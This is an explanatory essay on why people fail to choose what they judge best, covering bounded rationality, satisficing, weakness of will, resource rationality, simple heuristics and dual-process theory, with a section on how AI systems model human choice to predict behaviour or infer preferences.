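# Bounded rationality and why people do not always choose what they know is best

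## Three gaps between the best action and the chosen one

People often fail to take the best action open to them, partly because of bounded rationality, which means they choose only as well as their limited information, time and computing power allow. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" of theory with a chooser who has only the powers of real organisms. Philosophers have argued for far longer about a different failure, akrasia, or weakness of will, in which someone judges one action best but freely does another. Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens.

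Both failures can happen in one evening. Ruth has a report due at nine tomorrow morning. At lunch she planned to start at seven and finish by ten. At seven she picks up her phone instead. By eight she thinks she ought to stop and write, but she keeps scrolling until eleven. She also doesn't know that a colleague wrote nearly the same report last year, that it is in a shared folder, and that updating it would take forty minutes.

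The first gap is between the best action and the best one the person could find. Updating the old report in the folder was the best thing Ruth could have done, but it never occurred to her. The best plan she could find was to write a new one from scratch. If she had worked steadily on that from seven to ten, she would still have wasted more than two hours, and nobody would have called her weak-willed.

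At eight o'clock there is a gap between what Ruth judges best and what she does. Philosophers call a person's overall verdict on their options their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) notes that the phrase does not mean a superior judgement. The verdict can be wrong, but it has to take everything into account. Someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing the cereal is healthier, has done nothing puzzling if they think the mousse is the better dessert all things considered. Ruth's case is puzzling only if she has already counted the pleasure of the phone and still thinks that writing is better.

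If Ruth instead decides at eight that she writes better in the mornings, and believes it, her action and her judgement agree again. But she has still dropped the plan she made at lunch, so the gap is between what she planned and what she later chose. The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1999 that ordinary people understand weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, when the resolution was meant to withstand the very mood that led them to give it up. In *What in the world is weakness of will?* he and Joshua May kept the distinction between this and acting against one's best judgement, but called the claim about ordinary usage rash. The two are easy to confuse because people who revise their resolutions too readily will typically act against their best judgement as well. Dropping a plan is often sensible, for example if the deadline moves or Ruth breaks her wrist.

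The gaps can also cancel out. Suppose Ruth's manager scrapped the report at six and Ruth hasn't read the email saying so. Then taking the evening off was the right choice, even though she made it against her own better judgement. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives a more serious example. Emily keeps concluding that she ought to finish her chemistry doctorate, discounting her growing misery each time. She then quits on impulse, but she has good reasons to quit.

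### What "best" is measured against

The usual standard for judging whether Ruth fell short is expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. It can reflect anything they care about, including other people's welfare. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. By this standard, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

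Suppose Ruth can write the report tonight or early tomorrow morning, and there is a 60% chance that something will disrupt the morning. Writing tonight takes up her evening but ensures the report is on time, an outcome she values at 5. If she waits and the morning is disrupted, the report is late, which she values at 0. If the morning goes well, she has a free evening and the report is on time, which she values at 10. The expected utility of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should write tonight.

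If Ruth's utilities change slightly, to 4 for writing tonight, 2 for a late report and 8 for getting both, her ranking of the outcomes and the odds stay the same. But leaving the report now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which beats 4, so the phone is the right choice. (The figures come from an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.) An observer who sees Ruth on the sofa and knows how she ranks the outcomes therefore still can't tell whether she has made a mistake, because that depends on how much more she wants one outcome than another.

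Utilities like these can describe a person only if their preferences are consistent. Someone who would rather scroll than write, rather write than sleep, and rather sleep than scroll has circular preferences, which no set of utilities can describe. The standard places no other limits on what people want. It also applies to only one moment at a time. People change their minds, so Ruth is not irrational merely because what she wants at eight conflicts with what she wanted at lunch. Economists who want to criticise her for it need a further rule about how to weigh the present against the future.

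Economic man meets the standard because he has complete information about his options, perfect foresight about where each one leads, and the ability to work out which is best, however hard the calculation. He would have known about the shared folder. Ruth can miss it and still meet a weaker version of the standard, which is to do the best she can with the options and beliefs she has. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it even as an ideal, including goods that people cannot compare and a reasonable dislike of risk.

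### Describing, judging and advising

A theory that predicts what Ruth will do may not describe well what she ought to do, and a theory that does either may not give her useful advice. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988) named a type of model for each of these purposes and gave each type its own test. A descriptive model should match the choices people actually make. A normative model should be an acceptable ideal of rational choice. A prescriptive model should help real people decide better.

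Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it and 38 are alive after five years. All 100 live through treatment B, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as survival rates, 37% chose B, compared with 61% when they gave the same figures as death rates.

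Descriptively, wording changes people's choices. Normatively, it shouldn't, because the facts are identical. It is harder to say how to advise people. An adviser can show them both wordings together, but when researchers tried this, the answers were much closer to those given for the death rates, perhaps only because deaths are more striking. Most people who saw that they had contradicted themselves were inclined to change one of their answers but weren't sure which. An adviser who knows both the standard and the psychology still has to decide how to help them.

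The standard can also be bad advice. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, points out that calculation takes time, so a person who tries to maximise expected utility by calculating it may lose more than they gain. A rule of thumb can leave them better off by the theory's own measure. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the extreme example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

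Baron has another reason for keeping the three apart. Anyone who assumes that people are rational, and so bases the standard on what they do, will conclude that they are rational and need no help. He thinks economics arguably worked this way until recently.

### The rival explanations

Five accounts of Ruth's evening run through the literature.

- **Limited thinking.** Her time and attention are scarce, so she looks until she has a plan that is good enough (Simon's word for this is satisficing) and never finds the folder.
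- **Intuition against deliberation.** Dual-process theory holds that judgement comes from two kinds of thinking, and on this account a quick, automatic habit keeps her scrolling while the slow, effortful kind has too little effect.
- **Present bias.** She gives extra weight to whatever happens now, so the plan that looked right at lunch looks wrong at seven.
- **Akrasia.** She judges, even as she scrolls, that writing would be better, and she scrolls freely and intentionally all the same.
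- **No gap.** What people want is what they choose, a principle economists call revealed preference, so Ruth wanted an evening on her phone, whatever she says about it.

Some of these views are compatible. Limited thinking explains the folder case well but the eight o'clock case rather badly, so someone could accept limited thinking for the first and present bias for the second. The view that there is no gap doesn't fit with the others, because it leaves nothing to explain at eight o'clock. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a paper on how machines might learn human preferences, grants that revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but objects that people who fail to achieve a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to fail.

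### Three uses for a model of human choice

Engineers who build AI systems also need models of human choice, and how closely a model must match the way people choose depends on its use. A system might use one to predict what Ruth will do, to infer what she wants, or to decide for her as she would.

Predicting people's choices means predicting their mistakes, but it doesn't require knowing the reasons for them. Chess shows how different this is from finding the best action. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tried to predict which move a human at a given level will make, rather than which move a player should make. They tested 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each with a limit on how many moves ahead it could search. This is the standard way to weaken an engine, and a crude form of bounded rationality. The versions matched between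 33% and 41% of human moves, and the strongest was the best predictor even of fairly weak players. Limiting the search made the engine worse at chess without making its play more human. Their own system, Maia, learned from human games and did no searching, and at its best it matched over 52% of human moves. When they added search, which is crucial to strong play, accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points.

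*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) used the same neural network design both to play strong chess and to predict human moves. Training on an engine's games against itself produced a much stronger chess engine, and training on human games produced a model that correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves.

Not every system needs that kind of accuracy. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests giving a robot a deliberately simple model of people, in which they sometimes act from habit and otherwise tend to choose the better option, with random errors. The aim is to give the robot the right incentives, and a rough model may be enough for that.

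Errors in the model matter more when inferring goals, because nobody observes a goal directly and a model can predict very well while getting the goal wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that concludes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. Ruth's phone could make the opposite mistake and take four hours of scrolling as proof that she doesn't care about the report. To infer goals correctly, the model has to be right about how wants lead to actions, including what the person knew, what they forgot and how much weight they give the present.

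Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a model of human behavior can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the goal inferred from that behavior. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the second error grows only in proportion to the first. If those conditions hold, improving the model steadily improves the inference. One attempt at a better model, *More Than Irrational* (2025), represents users whose memory fades, so that an assistant can work out what a person has forgotten instead of treating them as irrational.

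When a hospital patient cannot speak, a surrogate should try to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard doctors call substituted judgement. If the patient's preferences are unknown, the surrogate decides based on the patient's best interests instead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) considers using AI for this task, partly because human surrogates often get the patient's wishes wrong.

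Christiano, writing about AI systems that learn what their users want, argues that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system mimic that person. A perfect copy of Ruth would spend the evening scrolling on the phone. To do better than Ruth, a system also needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write down than a complete account of how people behave. The system might leave out the scrolling and keep Ruth's view of what the report is for. If it also opened the shared folder, it would be doing something she would not have done, though she would surely be grateful.

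Other cases are less clear. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. The paper on AI surrogates attributes this to cultural differences over how to die and to a historical mistrust of medicine. A system that learns to copy those records will reproduce the effects of both, because the records don't show whether a patient was expressing a wish or protecting themselves out of mistrust.

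## How limited thinking leads people to settle for good enough

Ruth never opened the shared folder because she already had a plan that was good enough. She could have searched her email, asked around the office or gone through the folder file by file, but these searches take time, and she had no way of knowing whether one of them would save her more than two hours. Herbert Simon thought that people make most complicated choices in this position, and that economics did not explain how they do it.

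Herbert Simon first noticed the problem in the 1930s, while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he recalled that the school board and the public works department managed the playgrounds jointly and seemed to agree about their purpose, but kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. He had learned from his textbooks that they should shift money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure that good. The public works official saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation official saw it as a place for children to play together with adults to guide them.

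In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to how much economic man has to calculate, including valuing every outcome precisely enough to rank any two. Simon said there was no evidence that people do these calculations in real situations of any complexity. He couldn't rule out that people do them unconsciously, but he saw no reason to assume it.

Herbert Simon wanted a definition of rational choice that takes as given both a person's own limits and the world around them. He did not conclude that people are irrational. A runner's top speed restricts what she can do, and so does the amount she can hold in her head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives two examples of how tight these mental limits are. George Miller estimated in 1956 that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later researchers have put the figure as low as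 four. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that someone with only 140 independent beliefs would have to check about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to be sure that none of them conflict, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

### Searching until something passes

Simon's alternative, satisficing, takes four steps.

1. Set an aspiration level, the standard an option must meet.
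2. Look at options one at a time, and find out only enough about each to tell whether it passes.
3. Take the first one that passes, and stop looking.
4. If nothing passes, lower the aspiration level or look for options of a different kind.

Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but seldom has both offers at once. Offers tend to arrive one after another, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. Setting a minimum also helps when goals have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

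Chess players seem to work in much the same way. A player picks a move that might lead to a clearly won position, goes through the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. A player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without looking for another. Simon tried this procedure on two positions from the middle of a game. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of eight moves by each side, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

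That was one man experimenting on himself, but the psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others later studied expert chess players. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), reports that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. They remember many common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them, which helps them pick out the few lines worth examining. This may also be partly why chess engines with shortened searches turned out to be poor models of human players. The engines cut off every line at the same depth, while experts ignore nearly all the lines and follow a few.

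In his 1955 paper, Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they struggle, though he called this principle vague. Because the level can fall, a search will usually end. A persistent person may instead keep the same standard and widen the search. Simon gave some students and friends a business problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he had given them and tried to invent safer ones. Ruth might also have widened her search. If writing from scratch had looked impossible by nine in the morning, she would probably have looked for a shortcut and found the folder.

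### Is this just optimising with search costs?

Many economists accept that people settle for good enough but don't think this undermines the theory that people optimise. In George Stigler's influential 1961 account of search, someone buying a second-hand car keeps looking until another look would cost as much as it is likely to save. On this view, a satisficer is an optimiser who takes the cost of searching into account.

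A small example shows how strong the reply is. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 and costs 2 to obtain, and a refused offer cannot be accepted later. The seller must choose *r*, the lowest offer worth taking.

Another offer will beat *r* with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and by (100 − *r*)/2 on average when it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more offer, (100 − *r*)²/200. The seller should keep looking as long as this gain is more than 2, the cost of one more offer. The gain equals the cost when (100 − *r*)² = 400, or *r* = 80, so the best rule is to accept any offer of 80 or more. One offer in five is that good, so the seller needs five offers on average, at a total cost of 10. The accepted offer averages 90, which leaves 80 after the cost of searching.

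| Lowest offer accepted | Average number of offers | Average accepted offer | Average left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A seller with an aspiration level of 80 is both satisficing and optimising, and nobody watching the sale could tell the two apart. Simon knew this before Stigler wrote. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, he works out the best acceptance price for a house seller on each day and shows that it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing well from then on. The same is true in the table, where a seller who turns down an offer can expect 80. If there is a last day on which the house is certain to sell, the seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from that day.

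Simon objected that to calculate the right price, a seller needs virtually complete information about the offers likely to come on every later day. Someone selling a house for the first time doesn't have that information. Simon expected such a person to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in, without calculating any probabilities.

That cruder method does surprisingly well in the example. A seller who knows nothing about the market, starts by holding out for 90, and comes down by 5 after each refusal ends up with about 77 on average, only 3 short of the best possible result. If offers really run from 0 to 60, a seller who did the calculation for the wrong market and sticks to 80 will never sell, and will go on paying 2 for every offer. The seller who keeps coming down has a chance of selling from the eighth offer onwards, eventually sells, and nets about 28. Somebody who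 knew the true range could have made 44.5.

How well satisficing works depends on the starting standard, though. In the original market, a seller who accepts anything over 20 averages 57.5 and, with only one sale to make, cannot learn from having set the standard too low.

By 1976 Simon was calling behaviour substantively rational if it suits a person's goals in the given circumstances, however they arrived at it, and procedurally rational if it comes from appropriate deliberation. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through twenty towns has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from. Taking the shortest would be substantively rational, but if he can't find it, he needs a good way to look for a short one. Simon accepted that a theorist can always include the effort of computing and describe the stopping point as optimal, but he thought somebody still had to come up with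 a procedure that people can carry out.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon also conceded that, in the long run, aspiration levels that keep adapting might lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs. The economists' reply therefore works best for people with a lot of practice, such as dealers who sell cars every week, and explains much less about somebody selling one house.

The two accounts sometimes predict different behaviour. A seller who knows the odds has no reason to go below 80 after five bad offers, since the sixth is as likely to be good as the first was. A satisficer will accept less, but so would an optimiser who is still learning the odds, so sales records rarely show which account is right. Simon's solution was to watch people while they decide, second by second if necessary, and much of the later research does this.

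### Thinking only as much as it pays

Resource rationality keeps the economists' idea of a best trade-off but changes who has to work it out. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, compare the strategies a person could use to make a decision, where a strategy might be a rule of thumb, a habit or a long calculation. The best strategy *h* is the one that maximises

E[utility of the result of *h*] − E[cost of using *h*],

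where E stands for the expected value. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

Suppose that taking the first workable plan gives Ruth a result worth 60 and takes time and effort worth 1. Comparing three plans gives 70 and takes 6, and going through every file in the office gives 75 and takes 30. The net values are 59, 64 and 45, so she should compare three plans, even though going through every file gives the best result.

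Simon's complaint seems to apply here, because Ruth would need to know all six numbers. Lieder and Griffiths reply that she never has to solve the problem herself, because it has mostly been solved already through evolution, childhood and experience. These have left her with simple rules that suit the decisions she usually faces. Lieder and Griffiths also count the time and effort spent thinking, whereas Stigler counted only what was spent gathering information. They don't expect people's rules to be perfect, because evolution and learning have limits too.

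Someone making a decision faces a similar choice about whether to keep thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation as the improvement it should bring to the decision, minus the cost of deliberating. This calculation has to include the further thoughts that the computation makes possible. Checking whether a colleague has written about the same client doesn't improve Ruth's report by itself, but it might lead her to the folder.

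Psychologists can test these ideas by recording what information people look at before they choose. In one task, people choose between several bets laid out in a grid on a screen. Each row is a possible event, such as drawing a brown ball from an urn, with its probability at the side. The payoffs are hidden until the person clicks on them, so the clicks show what they looked at and when they stopped. Lieder and Griffiths describe how they and their colleagues used a computer to work out the best strategy for various versions of this task. When the stakes were low and one event was much likelier than the rest, the computer found a rule that nobody had described before, which is to satisfice by checking only what each bet pays if the likely event happens and taking the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this rule, specifically on the problems it suits.

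Experiments on planning use a similar method, with payoffs hidden at the stops along branching routes. People achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, although their next step matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. People can depart from the best strategy often and still lose little, as in the selling example, where the mistake of accepting 70 instead of 80 costs less than 2. People's aspiration levels also fell as they gathered more information, as they would under the best strategy.

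### When a simple rule is more accurate

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people often lose no accuracy when they use a simple rule to save effort, because in the right environment a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one. They call this ecological rationality. The idea builds on a second paper by Simon, from 1956, which focused on the environment rather than the person choosing.

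Their best-known rule is take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is bigger and knows a few facts about each, such as whether it is a capital, has a top football team or has a university. These facts are called cues, and the person starts with the most reliable one. If one city is a capital and the other isn't, they pick the capital and ignore everything else. If neither is, they compare the football teams, and continue down the list until a cue separates the cities. If no cue does, they guess.

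Take-the-best decides by the most important cue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest, which is sometimes harmless. Suppose the cues should have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up all the cues. If the weights were 4, 3, 3 and 3, the last three would add up to 9, and take-the-best would give the wrong answer whenever those three cues all went against the first.

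A simple rule could do better than a complicated method when both learn from a small sample. Apart from pure chance, a method's average squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. Bias is how far off its answers would be on average if the learning were repeated many times with new data. Variance is how much its answers change depending on which data it happened to see. Complicated methods tend to have less bias, because they can fit more kinds of pattern, but more variance, because they also fit accidents in the data.

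A commuter wants to know how long her Monday journey takes on average. The true answer is 35 minutes, against 30 on other weekdays, and single journeys vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 minutes (a variance of 100). After four weeks she could average her four Mondays, which gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 100/4 = 25. Or she could average all twenty weekday journeys. That estimate tends towards 31 minutes, which is 4 too low, but its variance is only 100/20 = 5. Its average squared error is therefore 16 + 5 = 21, compared with 25 for the Monday average, so she gets a more accurate estimate on average by ignoring a real difference between the days. The two methods tie at five weeks, and by eight weeks the Monday average is clearly better, with an average squared error of 12.5 against 18.5.

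Real predictions show the same effect. The psychologist Robin Dawes found that crude formulas that give every cue the same weight predict better than experienced clinicians' intuitions. One of his formulas rated a marriage by how often the couple made love minus how often they fought. Of thirty happily married couples, only two fought more than they made love, while all twelve unhappy couples did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gigerenzer's group later found that equal-weight formulas beat standard statistical regression, which calculates the weights from the data, when samples were small and the formulas were tested on new cases.

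For almost every standard data set, some simple formula predicts well, but the formula varies and none does well everywhere. People therefore need to know which formula suits the situation, and learning that takes experience. Dawes also pointed out that somebody has to choose the cues, and that this matters more than how to weight them.

All of this is compatible with resource rationality, and Lieder and Griffiths accept it. The two approaches differ in what they imply for a person who could think without effort. If saving effort were the only reason to use simple rules, that person would drop them. But the commuter with four weeks of data should still ignore the day of the week, even if thinking took her no effort, because she has too little data on each weekday and more thinking won't add to it.

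### Does every mistake count as optimal?

Nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes, so a theorist who wants to show that a mistake was worth making can assume that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. If Ruth misses the folder, the theorist can say that looking was too much effort, but if she spends all evening looking and finds nothing, the theorist can say that looking took little effort. Because the assumption can be adjusted to fit whatever she does, the theory explains very little.

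Several researchers who commented on Lieder and Griffiths's paper worried about how to identify people's mental limits. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford noted that there is no principled way to decide what these limits are, and that different models assume very different ones. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this is a bottleneck. A poor result could come from a poor strategy, a tight limit or both, and the result alone doesn't show which. But they denied that researchers can assume any limits they like, because their method requires researchers to base the limits on evidence or test them.

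Their method also tells researchers to revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails, and they suggest that assuming people are optimal can help identify those limits. Someone who infers a limit from a mistake can't then use it to show that the mistake was reasonable, because the limit has to predict something other than that mistake.

An old guessing experiment shows how that can work. People see a random series of Xs and Os, 70% of them Xs, and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. Always saying X would be right 70% of the time. Almost nobody does this. People say X about 70% of the time and O about 30%, which makes them right in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. Simon thought they were looking for a pattern that wasn't there. (The only exceptions he knew of were expert game theorists.)

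Edward Vul and colleagues later offered a resource-rational explanation. Suppose people decide by imagining what might happen, and each imagined outcome takes time. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining one outcome, people earn the most over many choices by imagining a single outcome and choosing it. They will then say X 70% of the time. Fitting this mistake is only weak support for the explanation, but it also implies that people should imagine more outcomes when more is at stake, and so move towards always saying X. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people did say X more often as the payments rose. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people might instead have stopped looking for patterns when mistakes became expensive.

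The approach can also be used to identify mistakes. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for speed as well as accuracy. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn points as fast as possible, and they find that people gather more than that. The approach therefore doesn't justify everything people do, although someone determined to defend this behavior as optimal could still add a penalty for feeling unsure to the calculation.

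A more direct test is to measure how much extra thinking helps. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes an experiment on AI models that would keep the model and the problem the same, vary the amount of computation at random, and record how often the model succeeds. Researchers could similarly vary how long people have to think. If more time hardly improves their success, giving up early was sensible. If it improves their success a great deal, anyone who defends giving up early needs independent evidence that thinking was a burden.

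### Ruth at eight o'clock

Limited thinking explains what Ruth did with the folder, but not what she does at eight o'clock. By then she has compared writing with scrolling and concluded that she ought to write, and more time, a better memory or a faster brain would not change her conclusion. Some economists suspect that even impatience partly reflects the difficulty of comparing payoffs at different dates, but Ruth has already made her comparison.

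According to resource rationality, relying on habits can be sensible because they save thought. That may be why she picked up the phone at seven without considering anything. Putting it down may also be too much effort. Lieder and Griffiths mention the mental effort of overriding an automatic response, and cite work that explains occasional lapses of self-control in the same terms.

But her better judgement is supposed to take everything into account, including the effort of stopping. If she counted that effort and still thought she ought to write, it doesn't explain why she went on scrolling. If she left it out, some part of her was responding to effort that she had ignored in her judgement, and an account of limited thinking still has to explain how that part came to determine what she did.

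## How intuition and deliberation can pull apart

Ruth kept scrolling after she had judged that she ought to write, so something other than her judgement determined what she did. According to dual-process theory, it was quick, automatic thinking, which often decides what people do without help from slow, effortful thinking. Writers have drawn versions of this distinction since antiquity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made it famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls the quick kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2.

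Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the names Type 1 and Type 2 because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism. They think quick responses come from many, including emotions, learned associations and skills practised until they need no attention. Type 1 thinking starts whenever something triggers it and needs very little working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and rearrange information. Type 2 thinking needs working memory and lets people imagine a situation without confusing it with the real one. Ruth uses Type 1 thinking when her hand goes to the phone as it buzzes, and Type 2 when she pictures herself at nine tomorrow with no report and works out what her manager would do.

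Evans and Stanovich hold that, in some conditions, Type 1 thinking tends to be unconscious and wrong, and Type 2 thinking tends to be conscious and logical. Popular accounts leave out the conditions. Someone who applies a rule hastily and gets it wrong, for example, is still using Type 2 thinking.

### Two ways to combine them

Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all hold that intuition, or Type 1 thinking, produces an answer first, and that people usually accept it. In their view, people sometimes use deliberation, or Type 2 thinking, to reject that answer and work out another. The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that both kinds of thinking start together and compete when they produce different answers.

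On the correction account, Ruth may not have thought about the report at all when she picked up the phone at seven. On the parallel account, she was already deliberating about it but followed her habit anyway. Evans and Stanovich object to the parallel account because fast thinking would always have to wait for slow thinking if both were to influence a choice. They also think working memory is too limited for people to deliberate about everything they do.

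### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

Most adults learned at school the algebra needed for the bat-and-ball problem, but few use it. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites an analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of people got the answer right. Frederick reported in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) that people who answered 10 cents, which is wrong, guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while people who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%. He took this as a sign that those who answered correctly had thought of 10 cents and rejected it, so they knew how tempting it was.

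Intuition and deliberation also seem to conflict when people judge logical arguments. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and 71% of people accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. In later experiments, people who had to hurry or hold something else in memory relied more on whether a conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. Evans and Stanovich point out that if hurrying only made the task harder, people would guess at random, and both believability and logic would influence their answers less.

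The bat-and-ball problem also tests arithmetic. It belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that predict how well people make various other decisions. *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* found that numerical ability accounted for those predictions, and that a tendency to reject tempting answers did not improve them. So a person who answers 10 cents may be bad at checking, bad at arithmetic, or both.

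### Answering twice

Someone who says 5 cents might have thought of 10 cents first and corrected it, or might have thought of 5 cents straight away. To find out which, researchers ask people for the first answer that comes to mind, then show them the problem again and let them take as long as they like over a second answer.

The researchers try to make deliberation impossible when people give their first answer. In *Adieu Bias*, a 2024 study of French speakers, people briefly saw a three-by-three grid with four dots in it and had to remember the pattern, which uses up the working memory that Type 2 thinking needs. They then had three seconds to answer a problem about probabilities before picking the grid they had seen from a set of four.

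Bago and De Neys (2017) tested the correction account by asking people for a first answer and then a final one. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, people corrected a wrong first answer about 10% of the time and gave the logical answer immediately about 30% of the time. So in roughly three out of four cases where people ended up with the logical answer, they had given it from the start.

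*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Many of the people who gave the correct answer, 5 cents, after deliberating had already given it under time pressure. Bago and De Neys suggest that these people used the extra time to check that answer.

This fits poorly with the correction account, which says that people solve such problems because deliberation corrects a wrong first answer. Being good at these problems also seems to depend more on accurate intuition than on correction. *The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting the first answer right, but only at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, in which hindering deliberation lowered accuracy only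 from 62% to 52%. Deliberation helped, but most of the people who could solve the problems could do so without much of it.

Even people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong seem to partly notice their mistake. In *Second guess* (2019), people could guess again after answering. Those who had said 10 cents mostly guessed lower, which is the right direction, although they didn't know the correct answer.

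A defender of the correction account could object that three seconds allows a little deliberation. De Neys admits that no deadline could rule this out, but he replies that stricter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged, and that the evidence for the correction account came from the same kind of restrictions.

*When Type 2 Processing Misfires* examined problems that set a stereotype against statistics, such as a description of someone who sounds like an engineer but was drawn from a group that is nearly all lawyers. Many people who seemed to answer correctly may have been reacting to striking numbers, whether or not the numbers were relevant. If so, a quick correct answer to such a problem needn't come from any grasp of probability. That explanation works less well for the bat-and-ball problem, where no number in the question suggests 5 cents.

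### What makes people start thinking

De Neys thinks the correction account has a deeper problem explaining how people know when to deliberate. If they deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the logical answer, but only deliberation can produce that answer, they would have to deliberate to find out whether they need to. Dewey replies in a commentary that one answer can still coherently be tied to deliberation alone, provided the claim is about which response a person selects. Dewey then asks whether the evidence supports that claim.

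In De Neys's own model, several intuitions can come to mind at once, and each has a strength between 0 and 1. A person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|,

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions. When *U* rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate, and when it falls below the threshold, they stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If 10 cents has a strength of 0.9 and 5 cents a strength of 0.3, then *U* = 0.4, and the person says 10 cents without further thought, perhaps a little uneasily. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, *U* is 0.9, so the person deliberates. They notice that 10 cents gives a total of $1.20, and its strength drops to 0.1. *U* falls to 0.6, so they stop deliberating and say 5 cents. If no answer comes to mind, both strengths are 0 and *U* is 1, so the person has to work the answer out.

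Deliberation doesn't always favour the right answer in this model. It can also find an argument for the wrong one and make that stronger.

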